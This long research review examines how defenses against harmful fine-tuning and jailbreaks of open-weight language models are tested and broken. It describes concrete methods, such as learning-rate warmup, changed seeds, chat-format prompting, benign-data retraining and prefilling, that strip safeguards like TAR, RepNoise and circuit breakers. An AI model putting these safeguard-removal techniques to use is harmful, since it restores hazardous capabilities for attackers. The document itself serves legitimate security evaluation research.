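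TAR made a smaller difference for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against Llama 3 with TAR and 72.5% against ordinary Llama 3. The same test included a model with circuit breakers, which the circuit breakers paper had not tested against fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against that model 84.8% of the time, so none of its extra protection was left.

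### Small changes that reversed the results

Qi and colleagues chose to study RepNoise and TAR because both papers stated a threat model and described conditions under which the defense would fail. The researchers mostly kept to those threat models and changed details that the papers had treated as unimportant.

| What they changed | Defense | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled the attacker's data, five runs | RepNoise | Over 90% of harmful questions refused | Worst run about as harmful as ordinary Llama 2, at two of three learning rates |
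| Used different random seeds, five runs | TAR | Accuracy near 25% for two attacks and about 45% for a third | Over 60% in the best run of each attack |
| Put the question in Llama 3's chat format, no fine-tuning | TAR, first release | About 25% | Over 45% |
| Trained only on data unrelated to the safeguard | Both | – | Most of the harmful ability came back |

The original RepNoise code presented the attacker's data in a fixed order and always picked the model's most probable answer, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues confirmed the published figures this way. When they shuffled the data, the defense held in some runs and failed in others, and the published result, which came from a single ordering, lay within that range.

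It is reasonable to judge a defense by the worst of five runs, because the attacker can test each fine-tuned model on a few questions and keep the one that works. If one run in three succeeds, five independent runs have an 87% chance of including at least one success. Five runs of 1,000 steps also total 5,000 steps, the upper end of the budget in the TAR preprint.

Switching to a standard training program made attacks on both defenses more reliable. RepNoise then gave no more protection than ordinary Llama 2. The programs differed in small ways, such as which parts of each example counted toward the error.

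The training schedule offers the best clue to how TAR works. Qi and colleagues noticed that attacks on a TAR model began with very large gradients, which often changed the weights so much that training failed. Attackers can avoid this by warming up, starting with a tiny learning rate and gradually raising it. One of the original attacks warmed up for 30 steps, then kept the rate constant, and it sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues warmed up for 100 steps and then slowly reduced the rate, the attack consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge. TAR had mainly made training unstable at the start, which resembles gradient masking in image classifiers.

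The chat-format result involved no tampering. The standard test scores only the letters A to D, but in chat format the first TAR model usually answered in sentences. Whether people or GPT-4o graded those answers, over 45% were correct. The second release fixed this but overreacted to harmless biology questions.

RepNoise and TAR were both supposed to have removed harmful information from the model, but training on unrelated data brought it back. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough. For TAR, Qi and colleagues used the same text that TAR uses to preserve the model's ordinary knowledge. As with RMU, the harmful information must still have been in the weights.

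Qi and colleagues suggest that the defenses may still increase the resources an attacker needs. They want researchers to say exactly which changes to a model a defense covers and to test that range thoroughly. They compare this to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer can decide whether that is enough. They also recommend reporting the worst case, since only two of the 28 attacks in the TAR preprint used LoRA, the most effective kind, and averaging the results nearly hid them.

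Tamirisa and colleagues largely followed this advice by lowering their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds. Qi and colleagues had run their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, which is within the preprint's budget but beyond the 500 steps in the published ICLR version, so the revision arguably put these breaks out of scope. The change hardly matters to a company deciding whether to release a model's weights, because an attacker who can train for 500 steps can probably train for 1,000.

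### Training for a little longer

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) examined 15 defenses against harmful fine-tuning and found that their training objectives follow four templates, each of which assumes a limited attacker. One defends against shifts of bounded size (as in Vaccine), another protects the representations the model had when the defender trained it, and a third defends against a short simulated attack (as in Booster). The last trains a link between harmful and harmless behavior, so that restoring the harmful behavior damages the harmless behavior. Once the weights are public, a real attacker does not have to stay within any of these limits.

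In May 2026, the paper's main claim was that a single adaptive attack could break several types of defense. In the October version, Zloczower and colleagues instead continue an ordinary attack for longer, which they call the "simplest escalation". The newer claim would be more worrying if it held generally, because an attacker wouldn't need to know anything about the defense.

They tested six of the 15 defenses on four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. The six don't include RepNoise or TAR. In each run they trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples three times over, for 3,375 steps in all, and tested it at 21 points along the way. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a judge program that scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for the harmful request.

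In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

The count of 72 out of 72 overstates the result because it includes any increase, and the smallest was 0.022, far too little to be useful to an attacker. The main exception was the VAA defense on the model Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But VAA also weakened the model's general abilities. Before any attack, the VAA model scored 0.425 on a short test of them, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr.

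These are some of the results at the highest learning rate:

| Defense and model | Harmfulness at release | At the end | General ability at release | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | – | 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455 | 0.255 |

Attacking Vaccine produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable. Attacking VAA on Qwen3 also raised the harmfulness score, but general ability fell to about the level of guessing on four-choice questions. VAA partly worked as a defense there, because the attack largely ruined the model.

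The evidence for the new title is also mixed. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so those defenses mostly failed to delay the attack rather than eroding under continued training. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each attack with one seed and one dataset, and that VAA on Zephyr might fail after more than three passes. Given what Qi and colleagues found about seeds, a second run might also have changed some individual results.

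### Attempts at a standard test

Steps are a poor unit for comparing attacks. The 3,375 steps that Zloczower and colleagues ran used eight examples each, or 27,000 in total. The 1,000-step attacks on TAR used 32 or 64 examples per step, so at least 32,000. The first attack is more than three times as long if one counts steps, but shorter if one counts examples. (The examples also differ in kind, since one attack used questions with answers and the other used passages of text.)

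Two 2026 projects try to make such results comparable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and searched for the best settings for each pairing of attack and model, typically with 40 tries. To rule out settings that wreck the model, it counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. On every model, at least one of these attacks raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

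Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with published defenses, including circuit breakers and TAR. Only TAR reduced the worst result noticeably, by 0.12. But TAR's MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for ordinary Llama 3. The 10% limit is relative to each model's starting score, so the attacked TAR model was much less capable than the others. *TamperBench* measures refusals, while TAR's main claim concerned hazardous knowledge, so this is not a full test of TAR.

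Hossain and colleagues also show how much a result depends on the attacker's training budget. They designed a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of Booster to resist it. On Qwen3, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 for every defense in the same experiment, tuned or untuned. Someone who tested only the weak attack could honestly have reported that Booster works very well. That result is relevant to fine-tuning services, because the weak attack resembles training on a customer's data that contains a few harmful examples, but it can't support a decision to release a model's weights.

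The other project measures the whole course of an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They test the model every 100 steps, up to 500, and calculate a "tamper resistance integral":

$$\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

*S* is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and *C* is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying them gives a low score to a model that is safe only because it has become useless. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are effectively averages over the run.

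TAR came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety score of 0.917 means it got only about 8% of the hazardous questions right, when guessing would get 25%. Its average capability score, 0.144, was also below what guessing would give. Most likely, the model often failed to produce a valid answer. *TamperBench* found a similar problem and attributed eight points of TAR's lost score to answers in the wrong format.

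A more basic weakness of the integral is that it rewards a model for being safe and capable throughout the attack, whether or not it resists change. Suppose an ordinary model answers half of the hazardous questions correctly from start to finish and scores 0.7 on the general tests. Its integral would be 0.35, enough for second place in the ranking, even though it never had a safeguard. The top two places went to models without a special defense, Phi-3 Mini and Qwen3 1.7B. Each test also used only 100 questions, so differences like that between 0.321 and 0.320 are too small to be meaningful.

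Both projects study attackers who train the model or, in one *TamperBench* attack, alter its internal representations. But some attacks need no training, as Kuo and colleagues showed for TAR. Developers also seldom run tests like these before a release. According to an August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have published fine-tuning attacks on it before release.

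### Never teaching the knowledge

Another approach is to keep dangerous text out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. They reported that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood. They also reported no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

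Those 300 million tokens are the most training any paper in this literature allows the attacker, but they are still a tiny amount next to original training. Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many. Many attackers who could not train a model from scratch could still afford an attack longer than 300 million tokens.

Filtering mainly fails against an attacker who supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous facts that appeared in its prompt, for example from a search tool. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so filtering can't protect a model that already exists. Casper and colleagues, whose team includes O'Brien, add that the filter removed many harmless documents. They conclude from several studies that filtering works for whole fields of science but not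 for general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. OpenAI's attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of the filter seem to matter. Hacking is particularly hard to filter for because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the explanation for these results. Leaving out a set of dangerous documents can ensure that the weights contain no information about that set. But the weights may still contain enough related science for the model to learn the subject quickly, and how fast it learns also depends on how the weights are arranged. For example, if a model with a single weight computes *wx*, a developer can store *w* as *v*/24. The model gives the same answers, but a change to *v* has one twenty-fourth of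 the effect, so an attacker who takes steps of the usual size makes slower progress.

The paper applies this kind of rescaling to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The table gives the median number of training updates a model needed to reach 60% accuracy on the attacker's training data.

| Model | Original scale | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 225 |
| Filtered | 150 | 125 |

Rescaling the unfiltered model's weights slowed its relearning more than filtering did, even though rescaling removed no knowledge. The paper concludes that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for the scale of the weights. Rescaling isn't a usable defense, because an attacker who has the weights can undo it.

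This seriously challenges the claim that filtering makes models hard to retrain, but it isn't conclusive. Accuracy on the training data can come from memorizing it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues were concerned with whether the model acquired hazardous knowledge in general. The comparison also doesn't affect the simplest benefit of filtering, that the model knows less about the subject before any attack. If an attacker can indeed teach a filtered model the subject within a few hundred updates, even perfect unlearning would not withstand training for much longer.

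## How one paper's scope spreads to later papers

The 500-step attacks on TAR and the single prompts in the circuit breakers paper were each chosen for one team's experiments. Later papers often keep such choices, because a team that borrows a test usually borrows its limits. These limits spread through shared benchmarks and attack code, comparison tables, reviewers, and surveys. There is often good evidence that a later paper has the same limits as an earlier one, but weaker evidence that the earlier paper caused them, because two teams short of time and computing power might well choose the same narrow test independently.

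### A shared list of harmful requests

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test procedures in earlier work on automated jailbreaks. Even changing only the number of tokens a model writes before a simple judge scores the answer could move attack success rates by up to 30%. They therefore published a common list of 510 harmful requests, with a fixed answer length and a common judge, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models.

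Many of the studies described earlier use HarmBench's list of requests. The circuit breakers team, which included several of HarmBench's authors, took its requests from the list, and so did Scale AI's human testers. A large comparison of jailbreaks in May 2026 still used HarmBench as its main dataset.

| Choice in HarmBench | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| One prompt and one answer per test | Conversations |
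| Greedy decoding | Less probable answers |
| Attacks that change only the input | Prefilling and fine-tuning |
| Defenses inside the model | Filters around the model |
| Any clear attempt counts as a success | Whether the answer would work |

Greedy decoding is the best-documented example of a choice carried over from earlier papers. Mazeika and colleagues write that they "follow prior work" in using it, and cite the papers on GCG, PAIR and a related attack called TAP. They also wanted to save computation. They left out filters even though they describe filtering as the most widely used defense in production. They chose the scoring rule so that a model that tries to write malware and fails still counts as unsafe.

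The list's 200 "standard" requests are modeled on earlier collections, including AdvBench. In a small check, a team member used a search engine to look for answers to 20 AdvBench requests and found them for half, so a model that gives those answers adds little to what an attacker already has. The team also wrote 100 new requests that depend on a supplied context, and the same kind of search turned up no answers for the 20 sampled. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on these contextual requests, so a later study that used only the standard ones would probably make models look safer.

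*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits HarmBench with a "clearly specified threat model". HarmBench does specify the requests and the scoring clearly, but its task definition doesn't limit what the attacker knows or spends. Its 18 attack methods range from gradient searches using a model's weights to handwritten prompts. Readers of the survey could easily mistake the benchmark's omissions for a considered view of who the attacker is.

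Researchers can reuse HarmBench's requests without keeping the rest of its procedure. Using those requests, Zou and colleagues added prefilling and attacks on embeddings, Scale AI's testers added conversation, and Kuo and colleagues edited the weights. The original paper's limits are more likely to spread when a team also reuses the attack code.

Attack code has settings that suited its first targets but may not suit later ones. GCG's usual goal, for instance, suited ordinary chat models but not circuit breakers. Choosing a better attack from published reports isn't easy. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) observes that each new attack on image classifiers appears to beat its predecessors, but is tested under a different setup and with a different number of calls to the model. A defense team that adopts the apparent winner may therefore be using a weaker attack than it thinks.

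### Comparison tables and reviewers

Researchers who propose a new method need to compare its results with those of earlier methods. Of the ten papers whose test procedures Mazeika and colleagues compare, five used GCG as a baseline for a new attack. The TAP paper also used the same test procedure as the earlier PAIR paper.

R2D2, a defense introduced with HarmBench, shows how much the choice of test affects a ranking. Its designers trained a model against GCG attacks, which they kept updating as training went on. GCG then succeeded against R2D2 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against the small version of Llama 2, and R2D2 ranked first by a wide margin. Averaged over a larger set of attacks, it came third, behind two ordinary versions of Llama 2. It had improved least against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues published both rankings, but a later paper that copied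 only the GCG figures would have made R2D2 look like the most robust model. Andriushchenko and colleagues later jailbroke it on all of their requests. The example shows that a team could design a defense to win a comparison, though it doesn't prove that anyone has.

Tables can also hide differences between attackers, because two results under the same heading may describe different threats. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) collected definitions of "white-box" from papers at leading security conferences. The definitions differed on whether the attacker has the training data, and one paper's "gray-box" attacker had the same knowledge as another's "white-box" attacker.

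The evidence that reviewers enforce customary settings is the weakest of the four. Huang and colleagues warned about what reviewers ask for but quoted no reviews. The *CachePrune* author who appealed to earlier work apparently expected reviewers to accept precedent, but that doesn't show that they demand it. Some public reviews suggest the opposite. Reviewers of the 2019 image detector, for example, wanted it tested against more attacks.

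### What surveys pass on

The May 2026 comparison that used HarmBench is *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey that also tries to organize its field. *SoK* classifies jailbreak attacks and defenses, then tests 13 attacks on ten models and five defenses on two.

Xu and colleagues allow attackers full access to a model's weights and gradients, but don't allow them to fine-tune the model, prefill its answers or see its training data. The stated reason is to study jailbreaks that come from "the model's own behavior" and not from external manipulation. These limits are reasonable for a study of prompts, but they make little sense as a description of a white-box attacker, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model and prefill its answers. The study also includes suffixes found with gradients, which are external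 manipulations too.

Excluding prefilling may have affected one of Xu and colleagues' main findings. Their 2026 study tested the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which had relied on prefilling to jailbreak Claude 3 Opus on every request. Without prefilling, the attack succeeded 5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never against three other models. Xu and colleagues credit advances in safety training, and they may be largely right. But the two studies also tested different models, so comparing them can't show how much of the drop came from excluding prefilling.

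The same study also widened the usual scope. It criticizes earlier work for relying on attack success rate alone. By its count, 20 of 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys do this, though its comparison table seems to show 18. None of the 28 measured how consistently an attack works across repeated runs. The study also includes attacks over several turns. Circuit breakers on Llama 3 cut the success of one of these, ActorBreaker, by only 24%, while they cut the success of several single-prompt attacks by about 90%.

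Its comparison of defenses is narrower. The best performer, Hidden State Guard, reads the model's internal representations and blocks suspicious prompts. It cut the success of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96%. Xu and colleagues conclude that filtering prompts before the model answers "works best", but say such defenses still need testing against attackers who know about them. The ranking is hard to rely on, given how the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested fared against such attackers.

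A survey can avoid adopting one narrow definition of the attacker by covering more of the field. For *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) searched four databases for work on the security of systems built on language models. They found 2,217 records, removed duplicates and screened the rest, which left 156 papers that proposed attacks or defenses. They added 42 more from those papers' references, for a total of 198. They fault many earlier surveys for covering a single class of attack, and note that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably.

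Their own review has a different scope, covering attacks on these systems but not the consequences of misuse, so it can't show how much harm a successful jailbreak does. "Real-world" in its subtitle describes the systems, while the 198 works it reviews are publications. A review of publications can include every attacker researchers have studied, but it will probably miss any they have overlooked, and it can't show which of the studied attackers are common.

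### Are language models harder to study?

Researchers may also rely on inherited tests because better ones are hard to design. Rando and colleagues argue that security problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those with image classifiers. They warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

The argument covers six areas: jailbreaks, models meant to resist fine-tuning, poisoned training data, prompt injection, unlearning, and membership inference, which means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The answer is clear for a classifier trained on a known set of pictures. It is less clear for a language model, which may be able to recount the plot of a Harry Potter book because its training data included reviews and fan discussions, even if it didn't include the book. Researchers used to check membership inference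 attacks by retraining the model without the item, but a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars.

Resistance to fine-tuning is hard to test because the tester has to search the possible changes to a model's weights. This space often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the space of changes to a picture, which is what someone testing an image classifier searches. The tester also has more training settings to choose, and so more ways to run the attack badly, as the experiments on TAR and RepNoise showed.

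The argument about definitions is strong for jailbreaks, where people disagree about what counts as harmful, and weaker for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues list prompt injection success as hard to define, but they also say the goal is often clear and researchers can directly measure whether, for example, an agent sent an email.

Their claim that problems are harder to solve has also held up only in part. They saw little hope of building defenses for language models on principled foundations, but plan-then-execute designs against prompt injection are a partial exception. Their view that people outperform automated attacks is dated too, since by late 2025 the automated search by Nasr and colleagues did almost as well as the best human contestant.

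Most of the 2018 image defenses also failed despite a precise definition, but the definition let other researchers show the failures beyond dispute. This supports the part of the argument about evaluation.

Rando and colleagues consider several opposing views. One is that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than image attacks, because a model should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Another is that newer models are already harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case. The results from Xu and colleagues allow a rough check:

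| Model | Average success of 13 attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 97.0% |
| o1-mini | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 61.8% | 95.0% |

Some newer models resisted attacks much better on average, but at least one attack still worked most of the time on each. Qwen3, one of the newest in the study, did no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figures in the last column are only lower limits on the worst case, since an attacker who combined methods or could prefill answers might succeed more often.

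### Do these attackers exist?

The opposite worry is that researchers study attackers who hardly exist. Apruzzese and colleagues, who included staff at Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence, examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks, 63% ran their experiments on images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only 20% tested a real machine learning system. According to the team's conference slides, three papers gave the cost of the attack or defense in money, and none counted people's time.

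Real systems can differ considerably from the models in those papers. Facebook's defense against spam had four layers, which checked in turn for automated activity, illegitimate access, suspicious behavior and forbidden content. Researchers mostly attack classifiers like those in the last layer. An attacker who sends thousands of test queries may never reach that layer, because the first is designed to stop automated requests. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer blocked them.

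To find out what attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade detection. The tricks were simple and often combined. Of the 100 pages, 25 restyled the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 used cropping. The researchers concluded that attackers had probably not used gradients, but couldn't be certain.

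The sample also contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A page with an attack that completely evaded the detector would have received a confident "harmless" score and been left out of the 9,174. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

A competition to evade phishing detectors showed that query counts can be a misleading measure of an attacker's effort. The winning team of two achieved perfect evasion with 320 queries but finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how others did. A single contestant also achieved perfect evasion, by day 12 with 608 queries. In a paper that measured only queries, the first attack would appear to take less effort, although it probably took more skilled labor.

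Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could reach. Only 4.1% described a system in which outsiders could both see the model and choose its inputs, as white-box attacks on classifiers require. Without the requirement to see the model, the share rose to 34.6%. All six kinds of attack they considered were possible somewhere, but they judged research "too generous" to attackers. They compared the number of queries companies allowed with the number that published black-box attacks needed:

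| Queries open to outsiders | Share of respondents | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. Few companies set their limit in the range where most papers fall, but the mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also has enough on the roughly 24% of surveyed systems that allow more. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, online communities and personal contacts, so the percentages are only a rough guide to industry as a whole.

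Neither study provides much evidence about attackers of language models. Apruzzese and colleagues mostly examined systems that detect abuse, and Grosse and colleagues didn't send their questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. For an open-weight model, every outsider has the access that only 4.1% of respondents described.

More recent evidence on misuse is consistent with attackers preferring methods that take little effort. Emily Jia, in a report for the security company ReliaQuest, describes criminals who mostly add AI to existing workflows to save time and make their phishing pages more convincing. ReliaQuest sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the subject. The finding also gives little indication of how often people defeat a model's safeguards, because it concerns criminals who use AI, and they may not need a jailbreak to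 write a polished support page.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has become a reason to leave attackers out of later work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade detection. It then argues that most defenses against such attacks are expensive and bring little return in network intrusion detection. That may be true in this field, where outsiders can rarely query the system. But a lack of evidence is a weak basis for excluding an attacker, and Apruzzese and colleagues answered their own question about real attackers in the earlier paper with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

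Attackers may also get similar results without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best one, whereas GCG would use gradients to choose promising changes. The successful prompt injection contestants didn't have gradients either. A gradient attack in a paper can therefore represent a patient attacker with other tools, though it may succeed faster than that attacker would.

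### The case for a narrow scope

Researchers need some narrow tests to learn anything general. Mazeika and colleagues ran every model through the same procedure, so they could show that larger models weren't harder to jailbreak than smaller ones in the same family, contrary to earlier findings. They couldn't have learned this by comparing figures from papers that used different answer lengths and judges. Letting each attacker do anything may make a test more realistic, but then it's hard to tell whether a better result came from the model or from a less skillful attacker.

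A narrow scope also makes a new problem manageable. Rando and colleagues suggest that papers state whether they aim to study a real security weakness or to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge them accordingly. An attack on a deployed chatbot can be valuable even if nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific work, they recommend small, formal problems that researchers can study rigorously. If the field can't solve those, they argue, it has little hope of solving the larger ones. Researchers spent a decade on one such problem, small pixel changes to images, without solving it, but they did learn how to recognize a bad test.

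Partial protection can be worth having too. Apruzzese and colleagues defend research on attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are common and a defense that stops them may be worth its cost. They praise the designers of FlowLens, a system for classifying network traffic, for testing it first against attackers who didn't know it existed and then against attackers with more knowledge and power. A company can look through such a series of tests for the attacker most like those it faces, which it can't do with an overall claim of robustness.

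All of these arguments depend on readers knowing a paper's scope, so they fail if the abstract omits the limits or a later survey repeats the result without them.

### What guidelines ask for, and whether they help

The advice on testing defenses has been consistent for years. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues told designers to defend against future attacks as well as existing ones. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues advise authors to state a precise threat model, test against adaptive attacks, run basic checks on their results and release their code. Apruzzese and colleagues add that a threat model should cover the whole system, including processing before and after the model, and the costs to both attacker and defender. They also recommend replacing labels such as "white-box" and "black-box" with an exact description of what the attacker can read, change and observe.

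Conference rules deal more with how authors describe their scope than with which attackers they test. In 2024, NeurIPS required authors to state in a checklist whether the claims in the abstract and introduction matched the paper's scope, and whether the paper discussed its limitations. USENIX's conditional acceptances can serve a similar purpose.

Adaptive attacks had become standard in papers on image defenses by 2020, which is some evidence that expectations changed what authors do. But the change began before the 2019 guide appeared, so the guide can't be the only cause, and nobody compared papers that followed it with papers that didn't. Releasing code was less widely accepted, and only 51% of the security papers surveyed by Apruzzese and colleagues released theirs.

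The evidence that guidelines made defenses or their tests more reliable is much weaker. Most of the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and in 2025 Rando and colleagues still found that many evaluations lacked rigor. The NeurIPS checklist didn't prevent the circuit breakers paper from claiming more in its abstract than in its conclusion. Authors can satisfy a rule that requires an adaptive attack by running a weak one, and a reviewer who reads only the paper may not notice.
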